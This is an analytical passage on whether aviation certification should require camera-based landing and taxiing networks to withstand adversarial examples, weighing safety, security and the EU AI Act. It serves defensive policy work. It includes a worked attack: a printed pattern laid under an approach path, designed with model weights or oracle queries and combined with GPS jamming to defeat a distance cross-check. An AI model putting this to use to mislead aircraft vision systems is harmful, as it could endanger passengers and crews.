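**The argument from noise.** Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the best case for a connection. They began with a linear model and added random noise of standard deviation σ to every value in an image. If the model errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error is

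**d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)**

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a small colour image with 3,072 values is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. A modest error rate under random noise therefore implies that an adversarial example is very close.

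Real networks came close to this prediction. For test images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to that of a linear model. On this account, adversarial examples and errors under noise come from the same region of wrong answers, which noise reaches occasionally and a search reaches directly at its nearest edge.

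This suggests that adversarial search is useful even when there are no attackers. Testing cannot easily measure an error rate of one in a billion, but a search can estimate d, the distance to the nearest error. If that distance is 6σ, the formula gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹. The estimate would need considerable supporting evidence before anyone relied on it, because Ford and colleagues tested the relation mainly at an error rate of 1%, the relation concerns one kind of noise, and a search may miss the nearest error.

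The same formula also counts against a worst-case requirement. Suppose a landing network with 786,432 input values errs on only one noisy copy of an image in a billion. A typical noisy copy lies about 887σ from the clean image, while the nearest error lies 6σ away, roughly 150 times closer. The network is very reliable under noise but still has an adversarial example nearby. Requiring the removal of that example would go well beyond what safety under noise requires.

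Ford and colleagues also tested whether training a network against one kind of change, such as adversarial changes, helps it withstand others. They applied simulated noise, blur, weather and digital distortions to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. The table gives the accuracy of three networks, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with random noise (σ = 0.1) |
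|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all distortions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training helped on average, but training with random noise helped just as much and doesn't require adversarial inputs. Both methods made the network perform worse in fog and at altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% with ordinary training to 55.3% with adversarial training. For a landing system, better resistance to pixel noise would not justify a runway detector that performs worse in fog.

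The result was starker on a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. An adversarially trained network resisted the small changes it had trained against, but its accuracy under "pepper" noise was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. Training a model to withstand one set of perturbations can therefore leave it fragile to others just outside that set.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to altered images, such as those with simulated fog, carries over to unaltered photographs that differ from the training data. The study evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, and 86 of the models used some technique meant to improve robustness.

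The main measure, "effective robustness", is a model's accuracy on the new photographs minus the accuracy that its score on the standard test would predict. This allows for the fact that better models tend to do better everywhere. On ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating the procedure behind the original one, effective robustness had almost no correlation with resistance to attack (−0.05) and only a weak one with resistance to simulated distortions (0.24).

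Video was a partial exception, which matters for a landing camera. Taori and colleagues took short runs of similar-looking frames and scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models did better than their standard accuracy predicted, by 6.7 percentage points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. However, adversarial training had also lowered their standard accuracy. Although they changed their answers less between frames, they scored on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than ordinary versions of the same network design, ResNet-50.

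*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) helps to explain why a system can have one kind of robustness without the other. Kindermans and Staats used an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary between classes and almost unlimited training data. Ordinary test errors mostly lay near that boundary, on images that people also find hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the search was restricted to images that the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled ordinary errors on hard images.

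The studies by Ford and colleagues and by Taori and colleagues are dated. They examined older classifiers, and neither tested a network that measures a runway's position. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not re-established a general link, though it explains more about when one might exist.

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied models that learn from misleading clues. In a well-known example, most training photographs of water birds have water in the background, so a model learns to rely on the water. They analysed a simplified version with one reliable feature and one misleading feature. They trained a first classifier, shifted each training example in the direction that would most mislead that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the result.

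When the misleading feature was easier to learn than the reliable one, the second classifier could come to rely on it even more, and did worse once that feature stopped predicting the right answer. The perturbations helped when the reliable feature was easier to learn. They also helped in many cases where the training data was only moderately biased, if the limit applied to each input value separately. These results come from mathematical analysis and synthetic data. If they hold for camera images, an applicant could not assume that adversarial training makes a runway detector more dependable at unfamiliar airports, and it might make the detector less dependable, depending on which background details were correlated with runways in the training images.

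Other recent results favour more direct methods. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 26 training methods and more than 100,000 models. A model that improved on one shift in the data tended to improve on others, and simple hand-designed alterations of the training images gave the best overall results. The study didn't test resistance to attack, so it isn't evidence against adversarial training as such, but it does give developers worried about weather a more promising place to start. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the effect of training data characteristics on robustness depends on the kind of perturbation, and that careful selection of data matters more than volume.

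The 2025 survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* finds that research on defences still focuses on attacks that limit the size of pixel changes and takes too little account of natural variation.

The evidence makes this premise hard to defend. If adversarial and natural errors are closely linked, developers can test for natural errors directly, which Ford and colleagues consider much easier than measuring adversarial robustness. If the link is weak, removing adversarial errors does little for safety in ordinary flight. The best remaining argument is that a search for adversarial inputs might find failures so rare that millions of flight hours would not reveal them, but none of these studies measured failures anywhere near that rare.

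### What survives if transfer is weak

Defenders of the requirement can point out that these experiments measured average accuracy over large sets of photographs, which is the measure they consider inadequate. A correlation of −0.05 across ImageNet models does not show that adversarial search is useless for finding a dangerous error on a particular landing approach. This is a fair objection to any claim that the question is settled, but it isn't evidence that the search would find such an error. An authority would want that evidence before imposing the cost on every applicant.

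Taori and colleagues warn against using their results to abandon research on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem. Their warning supports paying attention to attacks for security reasons, but the safety case was meant to stand without those reasons.

A better reply is to change the perturbation set Δ. Transfer matters only when robustness over Δ serves as evidence about a different disturbance, as when robustness to small pixel changes is used as evidence about fog. If Δ contains the disturbance itself, that inference is unnecessary. Elboher and colleagues define two such sets for the taxiing classifier. In the brightness set, every pixel shifts by the same amount b, which can take any value from −β to β. In the contrast set, each pixel's difference from a fixed mean is multiplied by a common factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Each set has one adjustable number, while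 an arbitrary pixel pattern has one per pixel, and both sets describe changes that daylight causes in a camera image.

A requirement over such sets would still be worst-case, because it would allow no exception between the darkest and the brightest permitted image. It would therefore catch failures in a narrow range of brightness that a handful of test images could miss. It would also state more precisely what EASA already asks for in general terms under LM-12 and LM-13. The findings of Kindermans and Staats suggest that a search confined to realistic images finds the kinds of errors that could occur in operation.

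Elboher and colleagues' third set, noise, is harder to defend on the same grounds. They let every pixel vary independently up to a limit ε, and attribute this variation to sensor electronics and low light. Those causes do produce such variation, but the set also contains the pattern that harms the network most, which random noise would almost never produce. Requiring robustness to that pattern makes sense if someone might create it on purpose, or if resisting it improves performance in real conditions, though the evidence that it does is weak.

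The safety argument therefore supports requiring vision systems to withstand every disturbance that flight produces and that engineers can define, such as changes in light, contrast and visibility. It gives little support to requiring them to withstand every small change to an image's pixels, because that requirement is justified only if someone might attack the system.

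## The case for treating attacks as a security risk

If vision systems need to resist every small pixel change only because someone might attack them, the requirement arguably belongs with the rules on attackers, which aircraft certification already has. The FAA has required protection against hostile electronic access to new large aeroplanes since the Boeing 787, and EASA added the same protection to its certification specifications in 2020. Supporters of this approach want applicants to treat an adversarial example much as they treat malware. Applicants would work out who could use it and what harm would follow, then add protection to match.

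The main argument for treating attacks as a security risk is proportionality. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation* (2024), a paper from the US manufacturers' trade body, describes putting more effort into more severe risks as a general principle of aviation. A uniform worst-case requirement would hold a network that gives the pilot a second opinion to the same standard as one that flies the aircraft. An authority could avoid that by limiting the requirement to higher assurance levels, but the network itself would still have to provide the protection, even where a second sensor would protect better and cost less.

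### The airworthiness security process

The European rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319, requires the applicant to protect equipment, systems and networks from intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEI) that may harm safety. The applicant must show that it has identified and assessed the security risks and mitigated them "as necessary", a qualification that makes the rule proportionate. EASA took the wording directly from a US advisory committee, according to FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024).

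EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) gives one acceptable way to comply. It recognises ED-202A (DO-326A in the United States) as an industry standard for the process. A companion standard, ED-203A (DO-356A), contains the methods. EUROCAE's *ED-203A Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) explains that aviation needed them because existing safety processes had not had to consider intentional disruption. The standards are still developing. EUROCAE's *Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards* (2026), which answers industry's questions about them, refers to ED-202B, a successor to ED-202A.

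The United States still had no equivalent general rule in mid-2026. The FAA proposed one, § 25.1319, in August 2024, and GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit for Congress, still described it as a proposal in July. The FAA imposes much the same duties through special conditions, which are rules for a single design with a novel feature. It issued 68 of them on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026) reported another in June, for Honeywell's modification of a Dassault business jet. The missing rule therefore makes little practical difference for large aeroplanes. The FAA proposes no counterpart for helicopters and small aeroplanes because it considers its general rules sufficient, whereas EASA has added security provisions for those aircraft too.

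The applicant begins the assessment by identifying what needs protecting and every interface, inside or outside the aircraft, through which someone could reach it. The applicant then describes threat scenarios, each showing how an attacker could use an interface to cause an unsafe effect, and rates severity using the same classes as the safety assessment, from Minor to Catastrophic. EASA's *Part-IS Implementation Workshop 2025* (2025), a set of presentations on the EU's information-security rules for aviation organisations, presents intentional interaction, alongside system failures and human factors, as a cause of familiar effects.

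The applicant next judges how easily an attacker could defeat the existing protection, and weighs this with the severity to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the applicant adds protection and assesses the risk again. A security assurance level sets how rigorously the applicant must develop the protection, much as levels A to D do for ordinary software. Level 3, the highest, is for the more severe threats. Verification combines analysis, review and what EASA calls security-oriented robustness testing.

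How an assessment treats likelihood matters a great deal for adversarial examples. The workshop slides give one formula that combines threat likelihood, asset vulnerability and impact, and another, for critical assets, that omits likelihood. Under the first, an applicant could accept a serious weakness by arguing that nobody has a reason to exploit it, while under the second it would have to show that the attack is hard or that the harm is limited. The slides concern organisations, not aircraft designs, but an applicant assessing a vision system faces the same choice about whether to count likelihood.

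### A worked example with an altered ground marking

Suppose a company seeking to certify a camera-based landing aid like Daedalean's considers an attack in which someone lays a large printed sheet on the ground before the runway. The pattern makes the network place the runway 400 metres too close to the aircraft, a figure invented for this example. On a standard 3° glide slope, an aircraft typically aims for a point about 300 metres past the start of the runway. The guidance would therefore bring it to the ground 100 metres short of the pavement, and it would be about 21 metres too low all the way down.

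The assessment covers this scenario only if the applicant counts the camera's view as an interface. An applicant who lists only data ports, wireless links and maintenance laptops would miss it.

An attacker could lay a patterned sheet on the ground under an approach path to mislead an aircraft's vision system. To design the pattern, the attacker needs to know how the network responds to patterns, either from a copy of its weights or from experiments on a similar model. Placing the sheet may be easy, because the land under an approach path is often outside the airport fence. Until somebody removes it, the sheet could mislead every aircraft that flies the approach using the same model.

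If a vision system gives wrong guidance without a warning, the failure is Catastrophic when the system flies the aircraft. When it advises a pilot, the severity is Major or Hazardous, depending on whose classification the authority accepts.

Existing protections may miss some attacks. A pilot who can see the runway may notice that the approach is too low, and many runways have lights that show when it is. Filtering over successive frames helps little, because an adversarial pattern is present in all of them. A monitor that checks for inconsistent runway measurements might catch a distorted runway but miss an undistorted one that appears in the wrong place.

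For the advisory version, the applicant could argue that the risk is acceptable because the attack is difficult and the pilot would probably correct the error. That argument is weaker at night or in poor visibility, when the pilot has fewer visual cues. It fails for the autonomous version, since a printed sheet could be enough to cause a crash. The workshop slides include the principle that a single information-security failure must not lead to unacceptable safety consequences, which is similar to the older rule about single failures of parts.

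The applicant could add a check that compares the distance to the runway estimated from the camera with the distance calculated from satellite navigation and a runway database, and withdraws the guidance if they differ by more than 100 metres. The attacker could then move the touchdown point by at most about 100 metres. With a shift that large, the aircraft would be about 5 metres too low but would still land about 200 metres past the start of the runway.

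This limit applies to any pattern, including those not yet invented. Even if the network violated the robustness formula on every image of that approach, the aircraft would still reach the pavement. There is still a worst-case guarantee, but it covers a comparison of two distances, which engineers can analyse completely, rather than a network with 786,432 inputs. This is the best technical argument for treating attacks as a security risk.

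This check depends on having an independent source to compare with the camera. Operators want cameras partly because they work when GPS is jammed, but an attacker who also jams GPS removes the check. The system could then refuse to give guidance, which is safe if the aircraft can go around and land elsewhere, but the operator loses the benefit it bought the camera for. Other functions have fewer alternatives to check against. A taxiing aircraft needs a check much finer than 100 metres to stay on the pavement, and a traffic detector may be the only equipment on board that can find an aircraft without a working transponder.

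The distance check is now a security measure, so it needs its own assurance level, presumably the highest for the autonomous version. Testers should attack the complete system, knowing both the weights and the 100-metre limit. An attacker who knows the limit would aim for an error of 99 metres, and a test designed to cause the largest possible error would not cover that case.

The applicant may also rely on assumptions about operations, such as regular inspection of the ground near the runway. According to the workshop slides, the manufacturer passes such assumptions to the airline in security guidance and maintenance instructions. That works for a laptop the airline owns, but an airline has little control over a field next to somebody else's airport, so inspection is weak protection against this attack.

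### EASA's security objectives for trained models

EASA adapts the AMC 20-42 process to machine learning in three objectives of its Concept Paper. The applicant identifies information-security risks that affect safety, including those specific to machine learning (IS-01), documents how it will mitigate them (IS-02), and verifies that its security controls reduce them to an acceptable level (IS-03).

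EASA lists evasion attacks first among the threats it suggests considering under IS-01, ahead of poisoned training data and "oracle" attacks, in which someone feeds a model chosen inputs and studies the outputs. EASA points out that an oracle attack can help someone prepare an evasion attack. The attacker in the landing example could use an oracle attack to design the sheet without seeing the model's weights. An applicant who follows IS-01 would have to consider such an attack, even though EASA's landing use case omits it.

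For evasion, EASA's example of how to verify compliance with IS-03 refers back to LM-13, which sets no minimum strength of search. Moving adversarial examples from safety to security therefore doesn't make the test any clearer.

IS-01 and IS-03 together could still be stronger than LM-13 alone, because IS-03 requires verification to account for the specific threat the applicant identified under IS-01. If that threat includes someone with a copy of the weights, a search that doesn't use the weights is inadequate. EASA doesn't state this interpretation, but it follows from reading the two objectives together, and an authority could insist on it without writing a new rule.

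EASA writes that there are no commonly recognised protection measures "proved to be effective in all cases", and that the protection of a machine-learning application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology. It concludes that designers should aim for systems that fail safely and securely when someone attacks them in a new way.

That conclusion favours protection outside the network, like the distance check. Supporters of a worst-case requirement can also cite the same admission, because a test result loses value as attackers find better search methods, while a proof that no change within a set can fool the network remains true. But the proof doesn't cover changes outside that set, so one limited to changes of two grey levels per pixel would not protect against an attacker who uses paint.

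EASA's Concept Paper also has a separate block of measures called "AI safety risk mitigation", which can help when an applicant only partly meets the objectives on learning assurance or explainability. EASA states that this block is not meant to compensate for gaps in information security. An applicant who has never assessed evasion attacks therefore can't cite a backup system in place of that assessment. The applicant can use the same backup as a security control under IS-02, but then needs a threat scenario and evidence that the control works against it.

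Because LM-13 is a learning assurance objective, an applicant with poor results on "adversarial" cases may be able to make up for them through the wider system. That allowance doesn't apply to IS-03, an information security objective, even though its evidence on evasion comes from the same tests. EASA doesn't explain what happens when a result is good enough for one objective but not the other.

### Whether paint is an electronic interaction

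The security route's main weakness is that it may not cover the attack in the example. CS 25.1319 and the proposed US rule apply only to IUEI. The FAA defines this as an event that could affect the aircraft because someone has, among other things, accessed, used, disrupted or modified "information and/or aircraft system interfaces" without authorisation. The definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, but not physical attacks.

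The FAA words that exclusion in two ways in the same document. A footnote, which cites an industry glossary, excludes "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming". Jamming is an example of a physical attack here, so the term includes energy sent at a receiver from a distance and could easily include projected light. The main text excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", which lists jamming separately, so "physical attacks" could have a narrower meaning there, such as damage to equipment.

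| Act | Reason to count it as IUEI | Reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that alters camera data on board | The definition includes malware | None |
| False GPS signal | The FAA lists GPS data among the sources of vulnerability | The attacker sends radio energy at a receiver, as a jammer does |
| False runway marking projected onto the ground | An external system feeds the aircraft false information | The attacker only changes the light that reaches a sensor |
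| Laser that dazzles the camera | It denies the system information | It closely resembles jamming |
| Paint or a printed sheet | It modifies information that the system reads | The attacker uses no electronics and alters a physical surface |

Paint is the hardest case to fit within the definition. The rule is about *electronic* interactions, and most people would call painting a runway a physical act. The FAA's list of entry points supports that reading, since it includes USB devices, mobile networks and satellite links but no cameras, though the list is only illustrative. The definition could still be stretched to cover paint, because a runway marking carries information and someone who alters it without permission has modified that information.

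The FAA excludes physical acts that damage an aircraft directly, such as cutting wires or contaminating fuel, partly because other federal agencies deal with them. That reason doesn't apply to someone who lays a sheet in a field to fool a vision system, since they never touch the aircraft and airport security measures may not extend that far.

EASA's reference to evasion in IS-01 doesn't settle the question either. An attacker could carry out an evasion attack by clearly electronic means, such as altering image data on its way from the camera to the computer. EASA also describes evasion in terms of *small* perturbations, while a printed sheet changes a few pixels a great deal.

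Some attacks could therefore fall outside both the safety and security assessments. The FAA's safety guidance excludes sabotage from the external events that an applicant must consider, and its security rule would exclude physical attacks. On the narrower reading, neither assessment would cover a painted pattern, even if its effect were Catastrophic. Combined attacks widen the gap. The safety assessment covers the loss of GPS as an ordinary failure, but nobody would necessarily examine a jammer used with a printed sheet, the combination that defeats the distance check.

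Industry methods don't obviously help. The *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions*, published by the standards body ASTM, covers threat identification, security measures and risk assessment, but its title, like the rule, refers only to electronic interactions.

The gap would be easy to close. The essential requirements of the EU's Basic Regulation, which the workshop slides reproduce, already provide a broader legal basis. They require designers to minimise hazards from "reasonably probable threats, including information security threats", inside and outside the aircraft. Because "including" leaves room for other threats, EASA could require an applicant to consider attacks that use paint without deciding whether they are electronic. There is still room to argue about whether such attacks are "reasonably probable". In the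 United States, the FAA could write a special condition for camera-based guidance that names altered scenes as a threat.

### The AI Act and the industry standards

The EU's AI Act treats accidental failures separately from deliberate attacks. Article 15(4), on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, so it covers a misleading shadow. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this resilience. Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It explicitly includes adversarial examples, so it covers a shape painted to mislead the system.

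Neither paragraph requires systems to withstand worst-case inputs. Article 15(5) applies the same proportionality principle by requiring measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The Act thus supports treating attacks as a security risk, both in how it classifies them and in how much protection it demands. Article 15(5) is also not limited to electronic attacks, so it can cover attacks made with paint. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or directly acquires, which includes a camera image of a painted runway. Aviation rules that take Article 15 into account will be narrower than the Act on this point if they keep the IUEI definition unchanged.

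CEN-CENELEC's draft AI cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, went out for formal comment in May 2026. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A large printed sheet might not meet that definition, but it would count as model evasion, which the draft defines without a size limit.

The draft covers testing in more detail than EASA does under IS-03. It has separate clauses on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, stating what the attacker knows, and setting acceptance criteria, all of which LM-13 leaves to the applicant. CEN-CENELEC state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative but must justify the choice in its documentation. The standard doesn't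 bind EASA, but an aircraft manufacturer could borrow the structure of its tests. The manufacturer would still need its own pass mark, because a general standard for AI systems can't determine how many metres of error a landing aid can tolerate.

Aviation's own committees have been slower to address attacks. In February 2024 the Aerospace Industries Association warned in a paper that the groups writing machine-learning standards were addressing unintentional errors but not attacks. The paper's contributors came from GE Aerospace, Boeing, Honeywell and Northrop Grumman, companies that would have to use the standards. They called it imperative that the first issue of the standards cover cybersecurity, because without guidance applicants might be unable to show compliance, and authorities could not then approve their systems.

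The committee has not taken that advice, and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 still excludes information security. Applicants can therefore expect a standard method for building their networks before there is one for defending them against attack.

Even the association's paper gives little help with altered images, because none of the threats it describes involves changing a scene so that a working model misreads it. It covers poisoned training data, deliberately introduced bias, extraction of a model for reverse engineering, and conditions that prevent a system from using its model at all. To certify the landing aid through the security route today, a company would first have to agree with the authority that the printed sheet is in scope, and then propose its own way of judging how difficult the attack is.

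## The case for leaving adversarial examples outside certification

A sceptic would ask why the company should have to assess the printed sheet at all. If authorities left adversarial examples outside certification, applicants would still have to show that a vision system copes with fog, shadows and sensor noise. They would not have to provide safety or security evidence about scenes that somebody had altered on purpose.

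Opponents of such a requirement argue that anyone who wants to endanger an airliner has simpler means than a pattern computed to mislead a neural network, and that airports already guard and inspect the ground where the pattern would have to lie. They also argue that early vision systems only advise pilots, who have other instruments and can see outside. Training a network for the worst case can make it less accurate on the ordinary images it processes on nearly all flights. Aircraft also already land using radio signals that an attacker could imitate, so the requirement would hold cameras to a stricter standard than the equipment they supplement.

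These arguments come from people with different purposes. Machine-learning researchers developed the ones about simpler attacks and lost accuracy, and an aircraft developer applied the one about attackers to flight in open airspace. The FAA and several aviation bodies made most of the others in defense of current practice.

### Simpler ways to cause harm

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers. Nearly all the papers assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether anyone with a real motive would accept those limits. In the usual example, an attacker makes tiny alterations to a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. The same attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which always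 works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. They looked for a real product that someone could attack only with imperceptible changes, and found no convincing case.

In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company developing autonomous aircraft, make a related argument about detecting other aircraft. They acknowledge that researchers have fooled a classifier by physically altering a stop sign, but consider it "impossible for an adversary to systematically affect large portions" of an image of open airspace.

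The claim that nobody can repaint the sky is probably right, but an attacker may not need to control a large part of the image. A distant aircraft may fill only one pixel, so anyone who controls how it looks controls its entire image. The claim also doesn't cover runways and taxiways, which people can reach.

The stop-sign comparison is weaker for landing guidance than for cars. A crude attack, such as covering the runway markings, would probably make the system lose the runway, which is only a Minor failure when a pilot can land by eye. The dangerous failure is when the system gives plausible guidance to the wrong place, which takes an attacker more skill to cause. An attacker could still choose a target other than the camera, which is the sceptic's main point.

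Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to study attackers with more freedom, rather than concluding that developers can ignore attackers. One of their experiments shows why. They tested the best available defence for a network that reads handwritten digits, which was to train the network to resist small changes to every pixel. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the network failed on every image. Drawing a random line across the image also made it fail, typically within six attempts and without knowledge of its weights. This network could have passed a certification rule limited to small pixel changes.

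They also accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. People would quickly repair a toppled sign, but a sheet in a field might stay there much longer if nobody recognised it as an attack.

### Security on the ground

The FAA already relies partly on other federal agencies to deal with physical attacks on aircraft, and a sceptic would treat altered markings the same way. Airports fence and patrol their runways, and staff will remove any strange shape they find on the pavement during an inspection.

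Airport inspections are best at catching large, obvious changes on the airfield. Inspectors look for things that could damage an aircraft or confuse a pilot, and a pattern that confuses only a neural network might look to them like a stain or worn paint. Even visible defects can persist. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that airport facilities contributed to 16% of the 51 accidents in 2025, and it includes inadequate markings and lighting among the hazards it wants airports to control. Airport staff may not inspect the ground beyond the fence at all.

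Policing also tends to start late. The US Government Accountability Office explains in *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026) that the FAA can investigate radio interference only after someone reports it, because the agency lacks the tools for continuous monitoring. FAA officials cited budget constraints. If altered scenes were also investigated only after a report, the first report would come from a crew whose guidance had already gone wrong, and an autonomous aircraft would have no crew to report the problem.

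### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust training can make a network less accurate on normal inputs. Gilmer and colleagues list eleven papers whose defences increased the error rate on ordinary test images, and argue that this also makes a system less secure. They give the example of a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an image that the model gets wrong. On an aircraft, the extra errors would occur on routine approaches even without an attacker.

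The loss ranges from almost 18 percentage points in Ford and colleagues' simulated fog to less than one on a set of video frames that Taori and colleagues used. These results date from 2019 and 2020 and concern general-purpose classifiers, so they are a poor guide to how much a runway detector would lose with current methods. An applicant could measure the loss directly by training its network both ways and comparing the position errors on the same approaches.

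Whether a given loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Suppose robust training costs c percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains g points on attacked ones, and that attackers alter a fraction a of all images. The robust model makes fewer errors overall if

**a·g > (1 − a)·c**

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The robust model therefore gained about 13 points under attack for every point it lost without an attack. A second robust model was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

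Attacks on runway images would presumably occur much less than 7.1% of the time. Suppose they affect one approach in 100,000, a figure invented for illustration. The calculation then strongly favours the sceptic, because even a perfect defence, which raised accuracy under attack from zero to 100%, would justify losing no more than 0.001 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, however, and aviation doesn't. If an error under attack is w times as harmful as an ordinary one, the condition becomes

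**a·w·g > (1 − a)·c**

Certification's probability targets suggest rough values for w. Suppose ordinary errors make the system lose the runway, a Minor failure, while attacks produce plausible wrong guidance, which is Major with a pilot and Catastrophic without one. The targets permit Minor failures 100 times as often as Major ones and a million times as often as Catastrophic ones. The table shows when a perfect defence that lowers ordinary accuracy by one point would be worthwhile.

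| System | Weight w | Worthwhile if attackers target more than about |
|---|---|---|
| All errors equally harmful | 1 | 1 approach in 100 |
| Advises a pilot | 100 | 1 approach in 10,000 |
| Flies the aircraft | 1,000,000 | 1 approach in 100 million |

At the hypothetical rate of one approach in 100,000, the sceptic is right about the advisory system but wrong about the autonomous one. The assumptions favour robust training, because real defences are imperfect and some of the extra ordinary errors might also produce wrong guidance. More realistic assumptions would raise all three thresholds, but the gap between the two kinds of aircraft would probably remain large.

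Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their paper. He thinks it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present. He also argues that security depends partly on whether errors are easy to find, highly repeatable and shared between models. A misleading pattern near a runway could meet all three conditions, since it would stay in place between flights and affect every aircraft whose vision model has the same weights.

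The accuracy argument also applies only to some defences. The distance check against satellite navigation leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the network performs as well as before. The check may sometimes withdraw good guidance, but engineers can adjust its limit without retraining the network. Lost accuracy is therefore a reason not to make robust training compulsory, but it doesn't justify leaving attacks unexamined.

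### Landing signals that anyone can imitate

The instrument landing system guides aircraft by radio signals from antennas beside the runway, and a receiver cannot verify who sent them. Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, showed that false signals could make aviation receivers display whatever deviation from the approach path the researchers chose. They also tested the effect on automatic landings in a flight simulator of an FAA-certified type.

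The simulated aircraft touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres to one side of its target. Shifting the indicated course by only half a degree caused the 18-metre error, which already put the aircraft close to the runway's edge. Changing the glide path by a tenth of a degree moved the touchdown almost 800 metres beyond the safe zone. Sathaye and colleagues did not try the attack on a real aircraft, so its effect in flight could differ. They note that GPS and the older radio aids also use unauthenticated signals, and that cryptographic authentication alone would not protect the landing system.

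Airliners have relied on instrument landing signals for decades even though attackers can fake them, and authorities have not withdrawn the system. A sceptic would see this as a reason not to require that cameras withstand adversarial inputs. An attacker who can send false landing signals also has little need to mislead a camera. But accepting one such weakness doesn't show that adding another is harmless, especially if designers intend the camera to check the radio signals.

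### What satellite navigation shows

Satellite navigation is a better test of the sceptic's argument, because aircraft now encounter interference with it daily. Jamming drowns out the signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data recorded on aircraft, which is more complete than voluntary reports. The rate of GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 57.1 in 2025, although the last figure is provisional. The aircraft that supplied the data lost GPS about 1.5 million times in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. Some of these losses had causes other than jamming or spoofing, such as solar storms.

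Spoofing, or deliberate deception, is growing faster than jamming. IATA's incident reports show that jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, while spoofing rose 193%. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backup navigation.

GNSS interference is most severe near Russia. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization that it had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025 (*123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, GPS World). In April it affected more than 27% of the region's flights. It also reaches countries far from any front line. *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (Noëth, 2026) describes an episode on 9 November.

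Aviation has largely coped with GPS interference. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency says flights remain safe because aircraft use several navigation systems at once, according to bb.lv's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026). IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, also credits redundant systems with keeping operations safe, though he calls the interference unacceptable. In 2022, an incident that GAO describes as spoofing delayed more than 230 departures around Dallas, and pilots used ground-based navigation and radar guidance instead of GPS. The RNT Foundation, however, writes that people have already died as a result of interference.

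The same record weakens the case for assuming that attacks will stay rare. The rate of GPS losses doubled in four years, and an aircraft design can remain in service for decades. An applicant who dismissed the threat in 2021 because it was rare would have been badly wrong by 2025.

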